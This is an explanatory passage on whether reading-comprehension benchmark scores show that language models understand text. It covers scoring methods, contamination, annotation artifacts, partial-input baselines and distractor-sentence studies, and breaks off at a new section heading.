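# Do reading-comprehension benchmark scores show that language models hold the knowledge behind their answers?

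## How reading-comprehension tests work

A reading-comprehension test for machines consists of passages, questions about each passage, and a key of correct answers. The system receives a passage with a question and returns an answer, and its score reflects how well its answers match the key. A test that many research groups use to compare systems is called a benchmark. Most systems tested today are language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). What they learn is stored in numerical weights.

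In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trace the data-driven form of the test to a 1999 set of 600 questions for third to sixth graders. Their own Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) had 107,785 questions. Researchers trained a system on most of the questions in a dataset of that size and tested it on the rest. Today's language models usually get only a few worked examples, or none.

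Researchers disagree about what a high score shows. A model can work out a correct answer from the passage, but it can also produce the same answer in ways that have little to do with reading.

### One item in five formats

The following passage is invented for illustration, though the events in it are real:

> Mount Tambora, on the island of Sumbawa, erupted in April 1815. Sulphur from the eruption spread through the upper atmosphere and dimmed the sun over the northern hemisphere. In the summer of 1816, frost killed much of the corn crop in New England.

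| Format | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank | New England lost much of its corn after the eruption of ____. | Mount Tambora |
| Span extraction | Which volcano's eruption led to the loss of corn in New England? | Mount Tambora, copied from the passage |
| Multiple choice | The same question, with the options Etna, Krakatoa, Mount Tambora and Vesuvius | Mount Tambora |
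| Yes/no | Did the eruption of Mount Tambora damage crops in North America? | Yes |
| Unanswerable | Which volcano's eruption led to the loss of wheat in New England? | No answer |

Fill-in-the-blank (or "cloze") items need no question writer. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) took the bullet-point summaries that CNN and the Daily Mail print with their articles and blanked out one name at a time, which gave them about a million items. They saw that some blanks can be filled without reading the article. For example, anyone who knows the Daily Mail can complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" They therefore replaced every name with a marker such as "ent381" and reshuffled the markers each time an item came up. Mount Tambora might become "ent4", and a reader could learn what ent4 did only from the passage.

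In span extraction, the answer is a stretch of text from the passage. For SQuAD, paid crowdworkers read Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote questions and highlighted the answers. They were urged to write the questions in their own words, and the interface blocked copying and pasting.

Multiple-choice tests can go further from the text. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) has 97,687 questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options, which can use any wording. A RACE-style answer to a question about the lost corn could be "a distant volcano had cooled the weather". This freedom also allows questions about a writer's attitude or the main idea of a text.

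The yes/no questions in *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) began as Google searches by people who did not know the answers. Annotators then looked for a Wikipedia passage that answered each question. The people asking had no passage in front of them, so they could not borrow its phrasing.

In all four formats, every question has an answer, so a system can pick the span that looks most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tried to fix this weakness in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018). For SQuAD 2.0, they added 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, each with a tempting wrong answer in the text. In the table, the tempting answer is Mount Tambora. The correct response is "no answer", even if the eruption also ruined the wheat, because the passage mentions only corn.

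The same percentage means different things in different formats because the score possible without reading the passage varies so much. Random guessing scores 25% on RACE. Answering "yes" every time scores about 62% on BoolQ, and declining to answer every time scores 48.9 F1 points out of 100 on SQuAD 2.0. On the original SQuAD, a random guess matches the answer key about 1% of the time.

### Exact match and F1

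Multiple-choice and yes/no tests use plain accuracy. Span answers need more lenient scoring, and SQuAD uses two measures that ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared tokens. Precision, P, is the share of the model's tokens that also occur in the reference; recall, R, is the share of the reference's tokens that occur in the model's answer; and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). With "Mount Tambora" as the reference:

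| Model's answer | P | R | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Tambora | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| the eruption of Mount Tambora | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Mount Etna | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tambora, in Indonesia | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0 |

Because F1 measures word overlap, an answer that names the wrong volcano can score higher than a correct answer with an added detail. Using several reference answers per question reduces this problem, because the model gets its highest F1 against any of them. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. For unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, a model scores 1 if it declines to answer and 0 otherwise.

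People lose points on these measures too. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers on the original SQuAD against the others', exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches came from including or leaving out extra words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". So the human score on SQuAD, which systems later passed, partly measures how consistently people decide where an answer starts and ends.

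### Two ways to score a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to text and can write, but it does not naturally highlight a span or tick a box. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain that written answers are hard to score automatically because the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising when two wordings mean the same thing are the models under evaluation.

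One way round this is to let the model write nothing. The evaluator feeds it the passage and question, x, and computes how probable each option, a, would be as the continuation. An option usually runs to several tokens, so the evaluator adds up their log-probabilities:

log P(a | x) = Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | x, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The option with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. Suppose "Mount Tambora" splits into three tokens with log-probabilities of −1.8, −1.5 and −0.3, while "Etna" is a single token at −3.0. The totals are −3.6 and −3.0, so the model's answer is Etna. Longer options tend to get lower totals because they have more terms to add, so many evaluators divide each total by the number of tokens. That gives −1.2 for Mount Tambora and −3.0 for Etna, so the answer changes to Mount Tambora. A less common correction subtracts the log-probability the option has without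 the passage or question, to measure how much they raised the option's chances.

Evaluators can also list the options in the prompt and compare only the probabilities the model assigns to their labels. Biderman and colleagues compared this method with scoring the answer text on ARC, a set of science exam questions without passages. Listing the options raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

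The other way to score a model is to have it write an answer and then grade the text. Either a program extracts the answer and applies exact match or F1, or a person or a second model judges it. Many commercial models can be scored only this way because their owners do not release the probabilities. For that reason, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, ranks options by probability for open models and grades written answers from closed ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), probability scoring is more common for models trained only to predict text, while exact match on written answers is standard for models further trained to respond to questions.

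Researchers currently use both methods on the same tests. DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage, appears in *Byte Language Models* (2026) with ranked options and in *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) as a chat question with an F1 score. No scoring method is always best. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compared scoring the answer text, scoring the label and reading free text, and each method gave one GPT model its best result on some tasks. Human accuracy was high on all of the tasks.

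### What "the knowledge behind an answer" can mean

Three different things go by this name, and a claim about one of them is easily taken for a claim about another.

A model can draw on three things to answer the question. The first is the invented passage, which says that Tambora erupted in 1815, that the sun dimmed, and that frost killed corn. The model has this information only while the passage is in its input. The second is parametric knowledge, the facts stored in the weights from training, which remain available without the passage. A model that has learned from a few histories of the nineteenth century may link Tambora to the failed harvests of 1816 on its own. The third is the linguistic or reasoning skill that connects the question to the passage. The passage never states that the eruption caused the frost, so a reader has to connect the dimmed sun to the cold summer, and also recognise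 that "frost killed much of the corn crop" describes "the loss of corn".

Test designers have tried to separate reading skill from background knowledge, with mixed success. In *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) reject questions that depend on an unrelated outside fact, such as the population of a country that the passage only names. But they accept that some background knowledge belongs in the test, because people understand a text in terms of what they already know. Rajpurkar and colleagues hand-labelled 192 SQuAD questions and judged that 9.1% needed world knowledge to match the question's words to the passage's, such as knowing that the European Parliament is a governing body. In one BoolQ item, the passage says that a series is filmed in Toronto and the question is whether it was filmed in the White House, so the reader must know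 that the White House is not in Toronto. The Tambora yes/no question likewise requires knowing that New England is in North America, which the passage omits.

Tests also differ in how much reasoning they require. Lai and colleagues classified 59.2% of RACE questions as needing an inference from one or more sentences, compared with 20.5% of SQuAD questions. Matching words or recognising a paraphrase is usually enough to answer a SQuAD question. Two models with the same score, one on each test, may therefore have shown quite different skills.

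### Four routes to "Mount Tambora"

Take the span question again, and a model that answers it correctly.

The model may have used comprehension, which is what the test is meant to measure. In that case, it would have found the sentence about the corn, traced the causes back through the cold and the dimmed sun to the eruption, and returned the name of the volcano.

The model may instead have used a stored fact. Tambora's part in the bad summer of 1816 is well documented, so a model could answer the question without the passage. The same is possible on tests built from Wikipedia, such as SQuAD and BoolQ, wherever the subject is well known.

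A memorised item is narrower than a stored fact. The model's training text included the exact question with its answer, and the model reproduces the pairing. Contamination, the presence of test items in training data, can happen without anyone intending it. Lai and colleagues collected RACE from three free public websites, so its questions were online before they became a benchmark. In *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of fully open models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) point out that the leading open-weight models come without their training data, which makes contamination hard for outsiders to rule out.

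The last route is a cue, a surface feature that predicts the right answer without comprehension. The question contains "which volcano", and the passage contains only one name beginning with "Mount". A system that matches the type of thing asked for to the only candidate will be right, and would still be right if the eruption in the passage had saved the corn. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example from SQuAD. The question begins "Finding what helps to determine if a fault is…", and the passage has "Finding the key bed in these situations may help determine whether the fault is…". A system can find the answer, "the key bed", by matching the words around it, with no knowledge of geology and hardly any reading.

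Some cues occur by accident in a single passage, while others run through a whole dataset because its writers had habits. In the multiple-choice version above, only the correct option occurs in the passage. If the question writers always took the right answer from the text and made up the wrong ones from memory, choosing the option that appears in the passage would work throughout the dataset. An annotation artifact is a pattern like this, left by the writers' habits and sufficient to give away the answer. A shortcut is a way of answering that relies on cues instead of the intended reasoning. Researchers look for shortcuts by withholding part of the item, such as the passage, and checking how much of the score remains.

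A model might also combine these routes, using a cue to narrow the choices and a stored fact to pick among those left. A correct answer would count the same toward the score whichever routes the model used.

### Two neighbouring tests

Much of the evidence on cues comes from natural-language inference (NLI). An NLI item has two sentences, and the model must decide whether the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. With the last sentence of the Tambora passage as premise, "New England lost corn in 1816" follows, "No crops failed in New England in 1816" contradicts it, and "New England lost wheat in 1816" does neither. NLI resembles reading comprehension because a passage should support the correct answer to a question about it. Training on NLI can also help with reading comprehension. Clark and colleagues got their best BoolQ result,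 80.4%, from a model first trained on NLI, which helped more than training on span extraction.

NLI is convenient for studying cues because the items are short, the labels are few, and people wrote the hypotheses in the large datasets on request, so their writing habits show up in the text. For the same reasons, NLI results do not necessarily apply to reading-comprehension tests. A cue that reveals which of three labels is correct may have no counterpart in a question whose answer is a phrase from a paragraph.

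Closed-book questions are factual questions given without a passage, such as "Which volcano's eruption led to the loss of corn in New England in 1816?" The model cannot take the answer from a supplied text, so these questions test its stored facts more directly than questions with a passage do. They cannot show whether a model uses those facts when it also has a passage.

### From a correct answer to knowledge

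Gardner and colleagues postulate that a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. They consider this ability sufficient for understanding but not necessary. A benchmark contains only a fixed set of questions by particular writers, often one to five per passage. The disputed inference is that, because a model answers these questions correctly and answering them correctly takes certain knowledge, the model holds that knowledge. Each of the other three routes is a way for the second premise to be false. Inferring missing knowledge from an answer marked wrong is no safer, since a model can know the answer and still lose the point for writing "Tambora, in Indonesia".

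## The case that high scores show comprehension

Supporters of this view can accept that any single correct answer might come from a stored fact, a memorised item or a cue, because their argument rests on many answers across many tests. If a model keeps answering correctly when the passages, questions and question writers all change, it becomes harder to explain its answers without comprehension.

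### Why ask questions at all

Gardner and colleagues rule out the ideal test of comprehension, which would check whether a machine gets meaning from text the way people do, because nobody understands that process well enough to use it as a standard. A test could instead ask a machine to fill in one of the notations linguists use for parts of meaning, such as who did what to whom in a sentence, but no notation captures everything a paragraph conveys.

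*Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) argues that question answering is a format for posing problems rather than an ability in itself. Questions can cover anything in a passage, including the order of events, their causes and the writer's purpose. Asking for a summary yields only one text per passage, and programs score summaries unreliably. Natural language inference (NLI) is also narrower than question answering, because any NLI item can be rewritten as a question with the answers yes, no and maybe, but most questions lose information when rewritten as NLI items.

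The question-answering format is mainly useful if a system has to understand the question. Gardner and colleagues suggest checking this by replacing each question with a number. If a dataset asks "When was X born?" about a thousand people, the question could be replaced with the number 7, and a system could learn to return a date of birth for every 7. They would call this task slot filling, because the wording of the question adds nothing. The same replacement would not work for SQuAD, where a system needs the wording to determine what to look for.

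Gardner and colleagues are less satisfied with the questions in existing tests. SQuAD's writers mostly took a statement from the paragraph and replaced a noun phrase with a question word, so their questions rarely go beyond the structure of one sentence. Few tests require a reader to follow a person through several sentences or judge whether an author is trying to persuade. Few require a reader to infer unstated consequences, for example that Bill will be sad if he loves Mary and she has just learned she has cancer. Gardner and colleagues assume that progress on a few dozen such skills would substantially improve machine reading. They need some assumption like this because their definition of understanding refers to "arbitrary questions", which no finite set of tests could otherwise represent.

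They also concede that question writers can easily leave cues that let a system skip the intended reasoning, which is a serious pitfall. Gardner (2019) defended the format, but in a workshop talk, *How will we know when machines can read?*, he called the benchmarks of the time "insufficient to convince a reasonable researcher that machines can read".

### The 2018 claim of human parity

In January 2018, Alibaba's system scored 82.44% exact match on SQuAD and Microsoft's scored 82.65%, against a human score of 82.304%. Fortune reported the results under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, quoted Luo Si, the company's chief scientist for language processing, celebrating "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension".

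The margins were small. SQuAD's test set has 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's lead came to about 13 of them and Microsoft's to about 33.

The human score was also a weak standard. This figure for SQuAD 1.1, like the 77.0% reported earlier for version 1.0, came from scoring one crowdworker's answers against the others'. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid the workers who gave these answers $9 an hour and advised them to complete five questions every two minutes, or 24 seconds and six cents per answer.

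*Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, gives an example of what lowered the human score. When asked for the home of the Scottish Parliament, one person answered "Edinburgh" and two others answered "Scottish Parliament building". The disagreement reflects the question more than anyone's reading ability. The article also quotes the language researcher Yoav Goldberg, who said that the human evaluation was meant to assess the dataset's quality, not people's abilities.

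Exact match gives trained systems an advantage over people. A system trained on 87,599 SQuAD questions can learn how much detail the answer key usually includes, while the crowdworkers got no feedback on their answers. On F1, people still scored higher than Alibaba's system, 91.2 to 88.6.

The 2018 results do support the more modest claim that the best systems, given a Wikipedia paragraph that was certain to contain the answer, could pick out the expected words about as consistently as a hurried crowdworker. That was rapid progress from 2016, when the best system in the original SQuAD paper scored 40.4% exact match. But the results could not show that machines read better than people in general, or that they could read anything harder. Later in 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, and described the record-setting systems as "still far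 from true language understanding". The best design they tested had an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1, but only 66.3 when trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5.

In a later study, *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) used a better human standard. Graduate students and postdocs from their team practised on 500 training questions, checking their answers against the key, and then answered about 1,000 test questions. They did significantly better than the crowdworkers and about as well as the best systems available by then. So models did reach the level of careful readers on SQuAD, but later than the press reported.

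### From one test to many

Even if a model earns a high score on one test fairly, it may have relied on cues. Sen and Saffari examined models based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on five question-answering datasets. They tested how the models handled unfamiliar kinds of examples, missing or incorrect information, and variations in the questions. No dataset held up in all of their experiments.

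The stronger argument therefore uses many tests. It is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever of several rival explanations would best account for the evidence. It runs as follows:

1. A model scores highly on one reading-comprehension test. Comprehension could explain the score, but so could cues in that test.
2. Other tests have different writers, source texts and formats, so they contain different cues.
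3. The same model also scores highly on those tests, including some whose questions were written after its training.
4. To explain all of these scores by cues, a sceptic needs a separate set of cues for each test and some account of how the model learned them all. A general ability to read would explain every score.
5. Comprehension is therefore the better explanation.

Schools reason similarly about a pupil who does well in several different exams, but critics dispute whether a test that is valid for people is also valid for models.

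The second step needs the strong premise that a cue useful on one dataset is useless on the others. Gardner and colleagues make a weaker argument that if shortcuts are "often dataset-specific", a model that succeeds on all datasets is likely to have better text understanding.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose a model that comprehends has a 90% chance of a high score on any test, and a model that relies on cues has a 20% chance. If the cues in four tests are unrelated, the chance of four high scores is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, for the first model and 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, for the second. The first model is then about 410 times as likely to get four high scores. But if the same cues work on all four tests, a model that passes one by using them will pass the rest, so its chance of four high scores is 20% and the ratio drops to about 3.

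Some cues that let a system answer without comprehension are probably confined to one dataset, such as a crowdworker's habit of making wrong options shorter than right ones. Others come from the test format. In span-extraction tests, where the answer is a phrase in a short passage, a system can look for the only name or date of the right type, or for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. After success on nine such tests, success on a tenth therefore adds little evidence of comprehension, and less than success on a very different kind of test would.

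How the model was trained also matters. In 2019, researchers commonly trained a model on each dataset before testing it there, which gave it a chance to learn that dataset's cues. Ten high scores from ten separately trained models would be poor evidence of a general ability. Gardner wanted researchers to test one model on all the datasets and to include test sets that have no matching training set. Today's language models come closer to this, but their training text may contain the older tests, so new questions are especially valuable.

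### New questions in the style of SQuAD

Miller and colleagues wanted to know whether SQuAD scores would hold up on new questions. They followed the original procedure, with the same interface and instructions, to build four new test sets, and ran more than 100 existing SQuAD models on them. They split the difference between a model's results on the old and new tests into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

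L is the model's loss, a measure of its errors. S is the old test, S′ is the new one, and D and D′ are the larger populations of questions from which they were drawn. The first part measures how far researchers have tuned the model to the old test by repeatedly checking their progress against it. The second part comes from the change in the kind of material, and the third comes from chance in drawing the new sample.

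One new test set used other Wikipedia articles, so the material was nearly the same. Scores there differed from the old ones by only 1.5 F1 points on average, and Miller and colleagues found no evidence that researchers had overtuned their models to the SQuAD test. The other three sets used different sources, and the models did worse on all of them:

| Source of passages | Average fall in models' F1 | Fall in practised readers' F1 |
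|---|---:|---:|
| New York Times articles | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

These results give the comprehension view some support. Models that did better on SQuAD also tended to do better on the new sets, and each extra F1 point on SQuAD went with 1.02 extra points on news, 1.19 on Reddit and 1.36 on Amazon. That pattern would be surprising if models had improved on SQuAD only by learning quirks of its Wikipedia articles.

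But the practised readers lost far less than the models when the source changed, so what the models had learned depended more on the material than human reading does. The new question writers also followed the same procedure as the original ones, so if SQuAD's instructions led writers to leave certain cues, the new writers probably left them too, and models could have used them again. The study is therefore good evidence that the models didn't rely on memorised test items, but much weaker evidence that they didn't rely on cues. Its models were also trained specifically on SQuAD, so current models may not show drops of the same size.

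### Questions from the day's news

A model cannot have memorised an article published after its training. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to separate what a model reads from what it already knows. Its program collects the past day's articles from about 30 news outlets and has GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write five multiple-choice questions on each. The correct answer has to appear word for word in the article, and at least one of the three wrong options should closely resemble the correct one. GPT-4.1 then discards any question with vague names or dates, or with phrases such as "according to the article". One question asks which hospital admitted Pope Francis on 14 February 2025 (Gemelli Hospital).

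Four doctoral students in computer science each tried 25 questions before reading the articles, and together they got 10 of the 100 right. After reading, they got all 100 right.

Li and colleagues then tested language models on 2,350 questions from 22 March 2025, with and without the source article. They also tried a version in which the model had to write a short answer instead of choosing one. These are the accuracies of four of the models, with the number before "B" giving the billions of weights in each of the last three:

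| Model | Choosing, no article | Choosing, with article | Writing, no article | Writing, with article |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 96.6% | 17.7% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 95.7% | 16.1% | 90.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.2% | 94.1% | 10.5% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1% | 59.1% | 4.6% | 70.1% |

Newer models have since overtaken all of those tested, but all except the three smallest of the 26 models in the multiple-choice test scored above 90% with the article. The clearest evidence comes from the written answers, where GPT-4o's score rose from 17.7% without the article to 91.8% with it. Neither stored facts nor memorised questions can account for most of that gain, so the models were getting the information from the passage.

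Without the article, GPT-4o scored 60% on the multiple-choice questions and the students scored 10%, but these scores are not directly comparable because the students' form offered "I do not know" as an option. That probably explains how the students scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. The models also had some advantages. A separate panel reviewed 200 questions and judged only 66% to be both clear and answerable only from that day's news. The failures included "When was George Foreman born?", which a model could answer from stored knowledge. Other questions concerned stories that had been in the news for months.

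The options may also have helped. If GPT-4o knew 17.7% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, it would score about 38% on multiple choice, well short of 60%. Strict marking of the written answers could explain part of the difference, since a correct answer in different words got no credit. But a model may also recognise an answer that it cannot produce, or rule out options that look unlikely. GPT-4.1 wrote all the options and may have its own writing habits, so even new questions may contain cues.

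Li and colleagues attribute the three smallest models' low multiple-choice scores when given the article to a limit on reading comprehension. But all three did better when they had to write the answer, and Gemma 3 1B rose from 59.1% to 70.1%. Choosing between labelled options seems to have been part of their difficulty.

OKBench does not show how much comprehension the larger models needed. GPT-4.1's instructions called for questions at several levels, from recall to inference, but also required an answer that could be copied from the article. Many questions therefore need little more than finding the right sentence, and their wording often helps with that. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues used BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query. Given only the question, BM25 ranked the source article first among the day's news 58.7% of the time. Finding an article is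 easier than finding an answer within it, but the result shows how closely the questions follow the articles' wording. The hospital question needs one fact from one sentence, while the Tambora question also needs an inference across sentences, and high accuracy on the first kind is weak evidence of success on the second.

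## The case that scores reflect cues in the questions

A system can earn a point by finding the sentence that best matches the question's words, or by recognizing how question writers tend to phrase false statements. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tried to measure how well systems could score by using such cues. They withheld parts of test items, planted misleading sentences in passages and corrupted training data, then checked how scores changed.

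Nearly all the systems in these experiments had trained on the dataset the test came from. The experiments don't show whether current models still use cues.

### How crowd-writing leaves artifacts

The best-documented case is SNLI, an NLI dataset of about 550,000 items. To build it, researchers showed crowdworkers photo captions. For each caption (the premise), a worker wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). A worker who writes many of these is likely to settle into a routine.

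In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) reconstructed workers' routines from the words that were associated with each label. For entailment, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral hypotheses, they added a reason or a modifier such as "tall" or "sad". For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no" and "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts any activity. "Cat" was also common in contradictions, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

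The instructions may have encouraged some of these cues. Their example paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral hypothesis. In the finished dataset, "animals" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment, and purpose clauses such as "to catch a stick" became a sign of a neutral hypothesis.

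Even the length of a hypothesis was a clue to its label. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments, perhaps because workers made many entailments by deleting words from the caption.

Each of these hypotheses can be correct, so someone checking the items one by one would find nothing wrong. The pattern appears only across thousands of items, and it comes from the way people produced the data. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, point out that negation words are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced NLI data but not in text that people write under more natural conditions.

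### NLI labels without the premise

If the hypothesis reveals the label, a system should be able to do well without the premise. Researchers test this with a partial-input baseline. They remove part of every item, train a new model on the rest, and score it on test items with the same part missing.

Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of adjacent words. Given only the hypothesis, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

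Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural model that saw only the hypothesis on ten NLI datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, but not on the other four. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request.

Crowd-writing can't be the whole explanation. A program generated the hypotheses in the SPR dataset from templates, yet the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for a model given the full item (80.6%). One SPR hypothesis reads "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which is likely to be true whatever the premise, since judges usually know what they have dismissed. Poliak and colleagues accept that such background knowledge, unlike statistical quirks of a dataset,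 may be a legitimate part of understanding language.

These baselines show what is in the data. To find out whether ordinary NLI models relied on it, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. They then tested three of the best models of the time, all trained on full items:

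| Model | All of SNLI | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

They concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap of more than 20 points suggests that cues raised the scores, although the easy items may have been easier for other reasons. But the classifier scores zero on the hard items by construction, and random guessing would get about a third of them right. The three models scored about 70% on these items, so they must have been using much besides those cues, presumably including the premise.

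### Reading tests with part of the item missing

Reading-comprehension tests varied much more. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained existing systems on versions of five datasets that lacked either a usable question or a usable passage. In some versions, they kept each passage with its answer but attached a random question. In others, they replaced the passage with gibberish that still contained the candidate answers, because some systems can only pick answers from the passage.

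| Test | Full item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |

(A different and weaker system produced the results in the last row.)

The worst results came from bAbI, a set of 20 tasks made up of short stories and questions that a program generates from templates, with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Kaushik and Lipton report that the passage-only system scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. On one task it scored 60%, while the system given both the passage and the question scored 39%. Some bAbI tasks ask yes/no questions, where guessing can score about 50%, but the passage-only system scored above 80% on four tasks.

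The Children's Book Test removes a word from a sentence and supplies the 20 sentences before it. When the missing word was a preposition, a system did slightly better without those 20 sentences than with them. Anyone who knows English can often fill in a preposition from the sentence around it, so this result may have little to do with artifacts. These questions test knowledge of the language, though they hardly test reading of the story.

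SQuAD and CNN looked much better built. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging" test. They suspected that models given only part of the input scored high on Who-did-What partly because, unlike CNN, it doesn't replace names with markers.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, found more cause for concern about SQuAD when they gave a system called BiDAF only the first few tokens of each question. Its F1 was 77.2 with full questions, 44.6 with four tokens, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. With two tokens, it still earned at least half marks on 22.4% of the questions.

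One of those questions asks when hackers got into Sony's email system. The passage contains only one expression of time, "November 2014", so a system that links "when" to dates can answer correctly by picking it. If there had been several dates, the system could have found the right one by matching words, because only one sentence looks related to the question. For 76.3% of SQuAD's questions, the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest.

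Sugawara and colleagues also filtered 12 datasets to remove questions that could be answered with these two heuristics. On the remaining "hard" questions in SQuAD, about 16% of the total, BiDAF's F1 dropped to 45.2.

Some of the drop in scores on every hard subset, including this one, must come from how its questions were selected. For multiple-choice tests, Sugawara and colleagues replaced BiDAF with the Gated-Attention Reader. On MCTest, a four-option test on children's-level stories, this system scored 4.3% on the hard questions, far below the 25% that guessing would give. Poor reading alone can hardly explain a score that low. The system had scored 34.3% on the whole test with full questions and 34.9% with one token of each question, so its answers depended little on the question. Removing the questions it got right from two tokens therefore removed most of those it would get right from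 the full question.

A fair objection to the Sony example is that competent readers also use the word "when" as a cue to look for a time. But the passage contains only one date, so a system could answer correctly without also understanding the sentence.

### Distractor sentences

A year before these studies, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had put the second date in. They added a sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage that looked like an answer to the question but wasn't one. Their procedure had four steps, which would work on the Tambora question roughly as follows:

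1. Change key words in the question so that it asks about something else. "Which volcano's eruption led to the loss of corn in New England?" becomes "Which volcano's eruption led to the loss of wheat in New Zealand?"
2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the real one, such as Mount Etna.
3. Combine the two into a statement: "Mount Etna's eruption led to the loss of wheat in New Zealand."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

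The correct answer is still Mount Tambora. In one of the paper's real examples, a passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. BiDAF answered Elway, but changed its answer to Dean after the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added.

Jia and Liang ran 16 published systems on 1,000 SQuAD questions and gave crowdworkers the same material:

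| Passage | Average F1, 16 systems | F1, people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One distractor, chosen at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| The most damaging of up to five distractors | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison. With one random distractor, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost about 29. The procedure in the bottom row keeps whichever version produced the worst answer, and with several groups of people answering, one of them is likely to make a mistake for reasons unrelated to the distractor.

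Jia and Liang call the weakness "overstability", meaning that the systems did not distinguish a sentence that answered the question from one that only shared words with it. This is stronger evidence than a partial-input baseline, because the experiment tested the systems themselves. They could answer the original question, but adding an irrelevant sentence changed their answer. Still, an average of 46.6 means the systems withstood many of the distractors.

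Training on distractors, an obvious remedy, could teach a model a new shortcut. According to Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, a model trained on distractors that always have the same form learns to ignore them. They therefore varied each distractor's position and false answers.

### BERT and argument comprehension

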